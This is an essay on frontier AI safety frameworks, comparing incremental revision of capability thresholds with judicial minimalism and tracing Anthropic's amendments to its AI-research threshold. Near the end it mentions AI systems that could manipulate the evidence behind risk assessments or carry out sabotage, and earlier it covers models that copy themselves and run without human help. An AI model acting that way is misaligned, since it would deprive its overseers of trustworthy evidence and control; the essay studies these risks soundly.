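# Revising AI safety standards in small steps, and the limits of narrow decisions

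## Thresholds, evaluations and what it means to revise them

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish safety frameworks that explain how they intend to keep those models from causing severe harm. In its framework, a company describes abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company promises to test for those abilities and lists the protections it will put in place once a model has them.

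METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing one, and four more joined later. Twelve had written one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and legislators have since built on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do.

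Companies also revise these documents often. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. One version changed little more than a footnote, while another restructured the whole document. Whether to revise a standard piece by piece or all at once is an old problem in law and public policy. AI complicates it because the models keep improving while people deliberate.

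### How the parts of a framework fit together

METR finds nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. The main three are a capability threshold, an evaluation and a safeguard, and the others cover matters such as how often to test, who oversees the process and when to halt. All twelve companies included a procedure for updating the document, but only nine included capability thresholds.

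A capability threshold describes, usually in words, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires more safeguards or scrutiny. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is similar. A model reaches it if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, relative to the tools available in 2021. A further threshold, "Critical", covers models that could open up a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical.

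Nobody can determine a model's abilities just by inspecting it, so the developer needs evaluations, meaning tests or sets of tests. For biology, these include questions written by experts, tasks that the model carries out alone, and "uplift trials", in which novices attempt something with and without the model's help. A poor score is weak evidence of inability, since better prompting or tools might have produced a good one. Developers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and seven of the twelve frameworks contain a commitment to it. Elicitation is easy to do badly. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public log of updates that, when it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer.

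One kind of safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions. The other limits how people use the model, through filters on questions and answers, customer identity checks, and monitoring for abuse.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes the link between ability and safeguard as an "if-then commitment". The developer commits to adding particular safeguards if a model gains a particular ability. This lets a company prepare for abilities no model yet has without paying for heavy protection years early, and it settles in advance when that protection is due.

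Suppose a company has a model called Alder nearly ready for release, and its framework uses Anthropic's wording for the CBRN threshold. The company first gives Alder a written virology exam, and Alder matches the experts. This says little about whether Alder meets the threshold, because answering exam questions is different from getting a novice through laboratory work. So the company recruits sixty people with science degrees, gives half of them Alder and half only a search engine, and scores the plans they produce. The Alder group gets 45% of the steps right, and the other group gets 30%.

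The framework sets no number for "significant" help, so a committee has to decide whether a gap of fifteen points qualifies. The committee can find that Alder is below the threshold, in which case the ordinary safeguards suffice, that Alder has reached it, or that it doesn't know. If a company doesn't know and treats the model as having reached the threshold, it is making a precautionary classification. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did this in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold. Alder's committee also makes a precautionary classification.

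Alder now needs stronger safeguards. While engineers install the filters and tighten control over the weights, the company tests Alder again to make sure it hasn't also reached the next threshold, for which these safeguards would be too weak. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, included this follow-up assessment. The policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds. If they were above a threshold, Anthropic first had to put the required safeguards in place and complete the follow-up assessment.

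The last judgement is whether the safeguards work well enough for this release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of large developers, treats this as a second threshold, which applies only to models that have crossed the first. Some developers make this judgement using a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular use. If the argument fails, Alder delays the release. In eight of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, the company also set conditions for stopping development.

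### Why an ability stands in for risk

Safety standards are meant to limit risk, the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Other industries limit it directly. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the source of these figures, calls such limits risk thresholds and regards them as the ideal basis for decisions about AI as well. It doesn't recommend relying on them yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. Aviation engineers have long records of how parts fail, but AI developers have almost no record of catastrophic misuse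 and must also account for adversaries who adapt.

Koessler and colleagues arrange the alternatives in a chain. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a rough proxy for its capabilities, which are a rough proxy for risk. Each step along the chain is closer to what matters but harder to measure. A developer can forecast training compute before training begins, so a compute threshold is useful as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. It is a bad basis for the decision itself, because better algorithms can make a small model dangerous and many large models are harmless. Capabilities are closer to harm than compute is, and they can be tested, though imperfectly. That compromise is why capability thresholds have become the most common type, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

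Koessler and colleagues propose setting capability thresholds with the help of risk thresholds: decide how much risk is acceptable, map the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and find the level of ability at which risk would pass the limit. Some invented figures make the dependence visible. Say a regulator accepts at most one additional successful biological attack in a thousand years, and analysts expect five groups a year to make an attempt with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

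0.001 ÷ 5 = 0.0002,

or one in five thousand, and the capability threshold belongs at whatever level of ability would produce that rise. If ten groups a year are likely to try, the permissible rise halves. The threshold should then come down, although no model has changed.

Real frameworks are not this exact. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies seemed to consider mainly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and hardly how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold stricter than the risk warrants. It also makes the threshold harder to revise, because later readers have little information for judging whether the original reasoning still holds.

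### Three kinds of change

Developers tend to announce every change to their safety arrangements as an "update". To make cases easier to compare, this section uses a working division of these changes into three kinds, though no developer sorts its own changes this way. The examples all come from Anthropic's log.

- A determination is a finding that a particular model has or has not reached an existing threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level AI research.
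- An amendment changes one threshold or clause and leaves the rest of the standard as it was. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for the production of novel chemical and biological weapons.
- A rewrite replaces the structure of the standard. Later in February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, which it called "a comprehensive rewrite".

A precautionary classification like Alder's is a determination, since it leaves the text of the framework unchanged. Changes to the text are amendments, and version numbers are a poor guide to their size. In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic made two fairly large amendments that it described as "minor updates". It added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two.

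Replacing a test amends a developer's safety framework only if the framework specifies that test, so a developer can amend its framework without noticing. Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation with ones it thought better, and acknowledged in October 2024 that an ambiguous passage in its policy could be read as requiring a policy update as well.

### Narrow and wide, shallow and deep, rule and standard

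The vocabulary for comparing small changes with large ones comes from American constitutional law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "minimalism" for judges' habit of deciding as little as they can, or "leaving as much as possible undecided" (quoted in Marquette Today's *Minimalism and Its Limits*, 2026). *Beyond Judicial Minimalism* (Sunstein, 2013) distinguishes two forms of minimalism, narrowness and shallowness. A narrow decision governs only the case at hand, while a wide one lays down a rule for many future cases. A shallow decision avoids any deep theory of the law it applies and rests on reasons that people of different outlooks can share, while a deep one commits the court to such a theory.

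A court reviewing a school's search of a pupil's locker could rule narrowly, that this search was unlawful on this evidence, or widely, that no school may search a locker without a warrant. Its reasoning could be shallow, saying only that the evidence was too weak by anyone's standard, or deep, drawing on an account of what privacy is for. Width and depth are independent. A speed limit, for example, is wide because it covers many drivers, and shallow because most of them accept it for all sorts of reasons.

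Determinations are narrow in this sense, rewrites are wide, and amendments fall in between, because an amendment changes a single clause that then applies to every later model. A capability threshold seems fairly shallow, because people who disagree about how much risk society should bear can still agree that a model which helps novices make biological weapons needs strong safeguards. A risk threshold would expose their disagreement, because someone would have to say how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty.

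Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content in advance ("no faster than 90 kilometres an hour"), while a judge gives a standard its content after people have acted ("no faster than is reasonable"). *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) points out that precision is a separate matter, since a legal command can be simple or detailed whether its content is settled before or after people act. A "safety standard" in the everyday sense can contain either. The European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training compute is a rule, while "significantly help" is a standard, so Alder's committee had to decide what it meant, as a judge would.

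Sunstein (2006), in *Problems with Minimalism*, links the preference for narrow rulings to a belief that standards are better than rules, and objects that both leave the hard decisions to others. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends a standard instead, under which developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

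The choice between a rule and a standard affects how revision happens. When a rule becomes outdated, someone has to amend it, and others can see the amendment. A standard can keep its wording for years while successive decisions change what it means in practice. If Alder's committee had decided that fifteen points was not significant help, the next committee would have found it easier to decide the same about eighteen.

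### Small steps under rapid change

Small steps are an appealing way for a company or a legislature to revise a safety standard when the abilities it covers grow quickly and nobody knows much about the next model. A company can decide about one model without a theory of all models, and if it amends one clause wrongly, it can change that clause back without rewriting the rest.

Narrow decisions can come too late. Safeguards against the worst misuse take money and time to build, which is one of the Frontier Model Forum's reasons for setting thresholds before development starts. A company that puts off each decision until a model makes it necessary may have the model before the safeguards are ready.

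The other danger is that small increases in risk accumulate. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum describes "risk creep", which can occur when developers compare each new model only with what is already available. Each release adds a little risk without crossing the threshold. If ten successive models each raise the existing risk by 5%, the total rises by 63% (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63), even though nobody decided that a 63% rise was acceptable. A fixed baseline, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, keeps the comparison from drifting. The Forum objects that a developer who keeps a fixed baseline may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that the threats it was meant to capture change over time for reasons that can be unrelated to AI.

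## Narrow and wide decisions in courts and public policy

Judges and civil servants have argued for decades about whether to decide things in small steps, and much of their reasoning applies to anyone who revises a standard under uncertainty. But some of it depends on features of courts that companies lack, such as opposing parties and a right of appeal.

### Why a judge might decide as little as possible

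In *Beyond Judicial Minimalism*, Sunstein credits narrow and shallow rulings with four advantages. They reduce decision costs, meaning the time, effort and conflict of reaching a decision. A judge deciding whether one locker search was lawful need not decide what schools may do in general, and colleagues who disagree about privacy can sign the same opinion. Such rulings also reduce error costs, the harm that wrong decisions do. When a court adopts a mistaken rule, the error affects every case the rule covers, including cases that nobody had in mind when the court wrote it.

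The other two advantages concern citizens. When a court leaves a fundamental question open, voters and legislators can keep debating it. Giving shallow reasons also shows civic respect, because one side loses the case without the state telling it that its deepest convictions are wrong.

Narrowness does the most to contain errors because it limits how many cases a bad ruling can affect. Civic respect comes almost entirely from shallowness, so a wide rule can also be respectful if it is shallow.

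In his earlier book *One Case at a Time* (1999), Sunstein finds narrow rulings most attractive when the facts are uncertain and circumstances are changing quickly, because later cases will probably prove any broad solution wrong.

### When small steps cost more

Sunstein also thinks that these justifications fail in many contexts. Many small decisions can take more work in total than one large one. In an invented example, a court can either spend 60 days working out a rule and then half a day on each case, or spend five days deciding each case on its own facts. After *n* cases, the totals are 60 + 0.5*n* days with the rule and 5*n* days without it, so the rule saves time from the fourteenth case onward. But if circumstances change so fast that the rule is useless after ten cases, the court has spent 65 days instead of 50. Which approach takes less time depends on how many similar cases are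 coming and how long the rule will last.

Narrow rulings can also leave other people with more decisions to make. In *Problems with Minimalism*, Sunstein gives the example of Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's votes on affirmative action. O'Connor was known for rulings closely tied to particular facts. In 2003 she voted to uphold the admissions policy of the University of Michigan's law school, where staff weighed each applicant individually, and to strike down the undergraduate policy, which gave minority applicants a fixed number of points. Sunstein objects that her preference for particulars became a constitutional requirement for admissions offices, and that this requirement is not easy to defend in principle. The offices then had to make thousands of fine judgements. People left with so many decisions may well make more mistakes in total than the court would have made by laying down a rule.

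Predictability suffers as well. Someone who has to plan ahead learns little from a ruling that covers only the last dispute.

In *One Case at a Time*, Sunstein prefers wide rulings when judges are confident that the broad solution is right, uncertainty would burden the courts and people who come later, and advance planning matters. A wide ruling is also easier to defend when it strengthens democracy, for instance by protecting the vote. By 2006 he was unwilling to turn such considerations into even a presumption for one side, and wrote that judges need to choose between narrow and wide rulings case by case. He still saw a place for narrow rulings, largely where they leave flexibility to officials who answer to voters.

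When a technology changes quickly, a broad rule is more likely to be wrong, but advance planning is also more valuable. Anyone who needs a year to prepare has to know now what the standard will require.

### NASA v. Nelson

U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed openly about narrowness in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011). Twenty-eight contractor employees at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, many of whom had worked there for decades, sued over the government's standard background check, which it had only recently extended to contractors' staff. One form asked about illegal drug use in the past year and any "treatment or counseling" for it. Another asked the employees' referees open-ended questions, such as whether they had any reason to doubt the person's honesty. The employees claimed that both forms violated a constitutional right to informational privacy. An appeals court found that the treatment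 question and the referees' form probably did.

It wasn't clear that this right existed. The Supreme Court had referred to something like it in two cases in 1977 and had said little about it since. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for six justices, assumed "without deciding" that the Constitution protects such a right and then argued that these forms did not violate it, whatever its scope. The government has more latitude as an employer than as a regulator. The questions were reasonable for an employer to ask, and the government didn't have to prove them necessary. The Privacy Act also restricted disclosure of the answers.

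Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wanted the Court to say that there is no such right. SCOTUSblog reported that they called the idea of finding one in the Constitution "absurd" and "farcical". Scalia also complained that an undefined right would invite more lawsuits and leave lower courts without direction. The American Prospect's *Scalia v. Minimalism* saw the exchange as a sign of a standing division among the Court's conservatives, with Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts favoring minimalism and Scalia and Thomas preferring clear rules.

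Alito replied in a footnote that the government had not asked the Court to rule that the right does not exist, so the employees and their supporters had understandably not argued the point in detail. Ruling on it anyway would have meant deciding an important question without hearing from the people affected. In support, he quoted a 1983 opinion that Scalia himself had written as an appeals judge, which held that appellate courts are not "self-directed boards of legal inquiry and research". In response to the practical complaint, Alito wrote that the Court had taken the same approach in 1977 and that he saw no evidence that those decisions had "caused the sky to fall".

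Alito's footnote just before that one weakens his answer by listing how lower courts had interpreted the 1977 cases. Many weighed the government's interests against the individual's, one appeals court protected only fundamental interests, and another had "grave doubts" that the right existed. No disaster had followed, but after more than thirty years courts could apply different tests to the same claim depending on where someone filed it. This is the burden Sunstein describes, and it fell on later judges and on people who could not tell what the law was. Alito's point about briefing is still a reason to wait for a case in which someone argues the question, but it is a weaker reason to leave the question open indefinitely.

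The ruling was also wider than its modest tone suggests. It covers reasonable questions "of the sort" on the two forms in any employment background check subject to the Privacy Act's safeguards. The Court left open whether the right exists, which it could do only because the government won either way. If the assumed right had entitled the employees to win, the justices would have had to decide whether it existed.

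### Muddling through, and when it fails

Public administration has a similar debate. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom compared two ways of making policy. In the one textbooks recommended, an administrator ranks all the relevant values, lists every possible policy, predicts the results of each and picks the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem, because people don't know how they would trade one value against another until they face a concrete choice, and they lack the information and time to examine every option.

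He argued that administrators actually make "successive limited comparisons". They start from existing policy and consider a few alternatives that differ slightly from it. Then they compare only the differences, choose an alternative, observe the results and repeat. They consider values and facts together. An official who must choose between a little more inflation and a little more unemployment doesn't need a general theory of how much each matters.

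Lindblom considered this rational, not just convenient. Past steps provide evidence about what similar steps will do, so an administrator avoids predictions that no one knows enough to make. Each step tests the last prediction, and mistakes can be corrected sooner when decisions are made close together. His test of a good policy was whether people could agree on it, whatever their reasons, so it was also shallow in Sunstein's sense. Liberals could support an extension of old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, and conservatives because it would weaken unions' demands for private pensions.

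He acknowledged that the method neglects some consequences and can miss an excellent policy that no series of small steps would suggest. His remedy was competition among interests, since another agency or pressure group will usually defend what one agency neglects.

Yehezkel Dror replied in "Muddling Through: 'Science' or Inertia?" (1964) that Lindblom's method works only if three conditions hold: the results of existing policy are broadly satisfactory, so that small improvements are enough; the problem stays much the same over time; and so do the means of dealing with it. A slightly better version of a bad policy is still bad. When the problem is new, there may be no existing policy to adjust, and experience with old problems is a poor guide. Dror worried that administrators would take Lindblom's article as a scientific excuse for inertia.

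Lindblom returned to the subject in 1979 and pointed out that small steps need not be slow. A quick series of them can change a policy more than a rare large reform does. This answers the charge of inertia, at least where the steps come quickly. It is a weaker answer to Dror's point about new problems, because quick steps still depend on good feedback between them.

Dror and Sunstein are discussing different things when they draw lessons from rapid change. Dror thinks it counts against small steps, which in Lindblom's sense are steps that stay close to existing policy. Sunstein thinks it favours narrow rulings, which are rulings that cover few cases. A narrow decision can still be a large step, as when a developer departs a long way from its usual practice by withholding one model from release indefinitely. If the developer instead raises the pass mark on all its tests by one point, the change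 is tiny but applies to every later model. So when conditions change quickly, it can make sense both to limit how far a decision reaches and to depart sharply from what worked last year.

### Critics of minimalism

Some critics think minimalism isn't a method at all. In *Reckless Caution* (2010), Tara Smith argues that the concept is incoherent because the reasons people give for it conflict. Minimalists appeal to stability, flexibility, humility about what judges know, and respect for democracy. But when an old precedent strikes down a popular law, stability favours keeping the precedent while respect for democracy favours abandoning it. Minimalism's supporters see its appeal across the political spectrum as a sign of neutrality, but Smith takes it as a warning that people can use the word to justify whatever they prefer. She quotes the lawyer Charles Cooper, who called minimalism "liberal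 judicial activism on the installment plan", a way of reaching a large result through steps too small to provoke resistance.

Law & Liberty's *Against Judicial Minimalism* criticises minimalism on rule-of-law grounds. On this view, a ruling based on peculiar facts gives people little idea of their rights and obligations and hardly binds the court in the next case, so minimalism maximises judges' discretion over time. In a speech that Marquette Today published, Judge Diane Sykes makes the related complaint that minimalists tell judges to defer to legislatures and precedents and to avoid broad pronouncements, except in cases where judges shouldn't do so.

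Smith's criticism is most damaging to minimalism as a complete theory of judging, which Sunstein no longer defends. Once he drops any presumption in favour of narrowness, he is left with a list of considerations that can support either a narrow or a wide ruling. The list can be useful even though it is not a method. But dropping the presumption strengthens the complaint about discretion, because if judges choose case by case whether to rule narrowly, they have discretion in making that choice and again in the next case, which a narrow ruling leaves open.

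Sykes adds that courts hardly need a theory of minimalism, because the ordinary rules of judging already contain much of it. Federal judges may decide only real disputes. They follow precedent and reason by analogy from earlier cases. These rules keep a judge's steps small and coherent enough for others to follow.

### Statutes or cases for new technology

Lawyers disagree about how much of this work to leave to courts when a technology is new. Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), argues against rapid lawmaking. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Members of the 118th Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI. Dickinson thinks lawmakers who act this early have to guess where the technology is going, and that large firms are well placed to shape the rules. He mentions a Mississippi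 law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. Meta can afford to comply, but the small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

He also warns about ossification, in which American agencies avoid revising outdated rules because issuing a rule takes so many procedures. They fall back on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are harder for outsiders to see and challenge. Dickinson would rely mainly on the general law of contract, fraud and liability for harm, and let judges adapt it gradually. His position combines the two sides of the earlier debate, since judges would extend wide principles in small steps.

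Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) examines this gradual process through fourteen private lawsuits over generative AI filed in American courts by October 2023. She argues that such suits already regulate AI, because companies adjust to the outcomes, and she sees benefits in this. A lawsuit requires a concrete injury, so a judge can ask whether specific parts of a book were copied and needn't speculate about the future of artists. Suits can also bring out information that companies would otherwise keep private, though not reliably. In a libel case that OpenAI was trying to move to federal court, the federal court ordered the company to give details of its ownership structure, and OpenAI dropped the attempt rather than disclose them.

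Solow-Niederman worries about which cases arrive first, because their facts may be unrepresentative. The photo agency Getty Images, in its suit against the image generator Stability AI, showed the court a generated picture of footballers with a badly bent leg and merged arms. A judge might react to the ugliness of the picture, which has little to do with copyright, and write a rule for every image generator. An early ruling can also have too much influence on later ones. In 2020, the publisher Thomson Reuters sued a company for using its summaries of legal points to train a search engine. Solow-Niederman warns that if the court ruled broadly, later judges might apply the ruling to chatbots trained on very different material. Most of the fourteen suits were also in one district, Northern California, and many of the plaintiffs were well-resourced authors, artists or companies.

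She suggests that the first court to face a new technology should consider ruling narrowly, and that the system may need more cases from a wider range of people. This seriously qualifies Dickinson's proposal, because gradual judge-made law corrects itself only if enough different disputes reach enough different judges. Liability also generally comes after the harm. That is tolerable for a copied book, where a court can order payment, but much less so for the catastrophic misuse that capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

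### From a court to a company

Sunstein's argument about costs applies fairly well to a company. Each decision takes staff time and causes delay, and a badly drawn threshold leads to the same error with every model. On the invented figures above, a company that assesses four models a year would need three and a half years to recover the cost of a wide rule. If it expects its rules to go out of date sooner than that, as Anthropic's frequent revisions suggest they might, it has a reason to spend less on making them wide. But narrow decisions also make planning harder, because engineers can't tell from a decision about the last model which safeguards to build next.

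Alito's reason for narrowness hardly applies to a company's safety team, which is the kind of "self-directed" board of inquiry that he thought a court should not be. The team can commission an experiment, consult outside experts, or take up a question before it comes up with a particular model. It can't excuse leaving a question open by saying that the parties failed to argue it. But it also lacks the opposing arguments that parties provide in court. Nobody on the committee that assessed Alder, the invented model in the previous section, had the job of arguing that the model was more dangerous than the test results suggested. Lindblom's remedy for neglected values is weaker here too, because outside groups can defend an interest only if they learn about the decision in time.

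The lack of binding precedent matters even more. Narrow rulings work in courts partly because judges must treat like cases alike, so many small decisions gradually form a rule. Solow-Niederman notes that if judges gave no weight to precedent, a court could settle a dispute without making any law for the next one. A company deciding about one model is close to that position, because it may treat the next model differently without explaining why, unless its policy requires an explanation. Staff may also follow last year's decision out of habit, although nobody tested its reasoning. Either way, the company lacks the process that turns narrow court rulings into a rule. It could recover some of that process by publishing its reasons for each decision and requiring later committees to justify any departure.

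*Judicial Minimalism in the Lower Courts* (2022), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that the value of minimalism depends on the institution, and that it suits lower courts better than the Supreme Court. Part of the reason may be caseload. The Supreme Court decided 57 argued cases in its 2020 term, while the federal courts of appeals decide nearly 50,000 a year. A lower court that rules narrowly leaves the larger question to many other judges and to a court above it. When the Supreme Court rules narrowly, the question may go unanswered for decades, as informational privacy did. A company setting AI safety standards resembles the Supreme Court in that it makes few decisions and nobody routinely reviews them. Unlike the Court, it can reopen a question whenever it likes.

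The democratic argument for narrow court decisions almost becomes an argument for wide ones when a company is deciding. A court that declines to settle a question often leaves it to elected officials, but a company that does so mostly leaves it to itself. Legislators can still step in, but a clear, published rule gives them more to examine than a series of separate judgements. Shallow reasons are still useful, because they let staff, customers and governments with different views of risk accept the same safeguard.

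Alito's technique closely resembles the precautionary classification, which also rests on an assumption about an open question. The assumption in *NASA v. Nelson* changed nothing for the parties, because the government won either way, but a precautionary classification triggers safeguards that cost money and may inconvenience legitimate users. It also gives the company a reason to settle the question later, if only to find out whether it still needs the safeguards.

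## Anthropic's amendments to single thresholds

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times, and five of those revisions changed how it defines dangerous progress towards AI that does AI research. The company watches for this progress because AI that speeds up AI research could also bring forward every other dangerous ability, leaving less time to prepare. This progress is also awkward to test for, because it depends on how fast a whole company is improving its models and how much of that speed comes from the models themselves. An examiner can't measure that just by setting a model questions, as they could for virology.

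### From self-replication to automated research

The first version, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Its closest threshold was for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning roughly that a model could copy itself, obtain money and computers, and keep running without human help. A model that reached it needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the tier above Anthropic's ordinary protections.

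In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get more testing, and the company would speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but reaching the checkpoint would not automatically require those safeguards. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had picked the original trigger to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It no longer believed that self-replication at that level called for ASL-3.

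Taken alone, this change loosened the policy. But version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI systems that could "significantly advance AI development", which was more closely tied to the danger than the stopgap Anthropic had dropped. Anthropic feared that such systems would improve faster than it could evaluate them, and thought they might give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

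Anthropic also changed how it would decide whether a model had reached a threshold, replacing what Kaplow would call a rule with a standard. Under the first version, it ran tests that it had specified in advance. From version 2.0, it had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below each threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

Version 2.1, from March 2025, split the AI research threshold in two. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It reached the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in training compute and in how efficiently algorithms use it. The split made the threshold clearer because a committee can judge whether a model does a junior researcher's job without forecasting the whole company's rate of progress.

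In the same version, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the next level's evaluations by the time it had built models at the current level. It argued that thresholds don't naturally come in matching sets, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a more sensible way to organise thresholds, but the old promise also set a deadline for writing tests.

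### The wordings side by side

Anthropic restated the threshold in its complete rewrite of February 2026 and amended it twice in the next five months. The table gives each wording in shortened form.

| Version | Date | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | The model can replicate and adapt autonomously (no threshold for AI research) |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | The system can "significantly advance AI development" |
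| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: it can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: it can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or capabilities are improving at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
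| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but the rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has observed over an extended period without such help, and further acceleration must seem "likely" |

Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that its phrase about compressing two years into one could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and noted that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

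The two readings gave very different results. METR spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Capabilities, meanwhile, were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The productivity figure comes from interviews and informal polls and may be badly inflated. But even at a quarter of that figure, Anthropic would have been well past the threshold under the reading it rejected.

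Anthropic called the April changes "minor updates" that did not significantly alter the substance. Its changelog, however, lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold, which Anthropic says it made to reflect its original intent. That may well have been what it always meant, but it chose the one of two plausible readings that made the threshold harder to reach.

The April wording also introduced a different baseline. Progress from 2018 to 2024 is documented, whereas nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would now be progressing without AI.

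### What a doubled rate means

Anthropic gives an example in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before, and that better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit. The effective scale-up is then

3 × 3 = 9.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. The second year multiplies the result of the first, so the scale-up becomes

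9 × 9 = 81.

A pace *k* times the baseline gives a yearly scale-up of 9<sup>*k*</sup>. Doubling the baseline pace therefore gives 81× a year, not 18×. A scale-up of 18× a year is only about 1.3 times the baseline pace, because 9<sup>1.3</sup> ≈ 18. These figures are only illustrative, since the threshold concerns the models' overall capabilities and effective scale-up is one rough way of thinking about them.

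### The case that version 3.4 excludes

The July amendment settled how to treat a harder case, in which AI contributes a great deal to research but the pace of progress stays level because something else is slowing down. For example, if chips became scarce and the easy algorithmic ideas ran out, the yearly scale-up without AI could fall from 9× to 3×. That would be half the old rate, since reaching 9× would take two years instead of one. AI tools could then make up the whole loss and keep progress at 9×.

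Write *r* for the actual rate of progress, *c* for the rate expected without AI, and *f* for the fastest extended rate on record without significant help from AI, where "extended" means at least three model generations. Setting the old pace at 1, the example has *r* = 1, *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 1. Version 3.1 required

*r* ≥ 2*c*,

which holds, because 1 is twice 0.5. Version 3.4 requires

*r* ≥ 2 × (the larger of *c* and *f*),

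which fails, because 1 is less than 2. To pass, Anthropic would have to reach a scale-up of 81× a year.

Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each round speeds up the next. If other factors keep cancelling AI's contribution, there is a strong argument that the trend will continue as before. The company admits in the same changelog entry that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

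A good argument for the new wording is that, whenever *f* is at least as large as *c*, the committee can compare the current rate with a rate on record and doesn't need to know exactly how fast progress would have been without AI. It must still judge whether automation plausibly explains the doubling, but that is easier than estimating *c*.

The argument against it is that a cancelling factor can disappear. If the chip shortage in the example ended, progress would jump to a pace that AI had already made possible, and Anthropic would have had no warning from this threshold. Some of the danger also has little to do with speed. In the policy, Anthropic worries that AI systems at this level might produce much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. That could be just as true when the pace of progress is steady. Another threshold, for AI systems that could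 plausibly carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, covers part of this gap, as does the alternative test of whether AI could replace the entire research staff.

Version 3.4 is clearer than version 3.1 but looser. Any rate of progress that satisfies the July condition also satisfies the April one, but the example shows that some rates satisfy only the April one. The change from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" also loosens the standard. A good changelog entry should make an amendment easy to criticise, and this one does because Anthropic was open about the case it was excluding.

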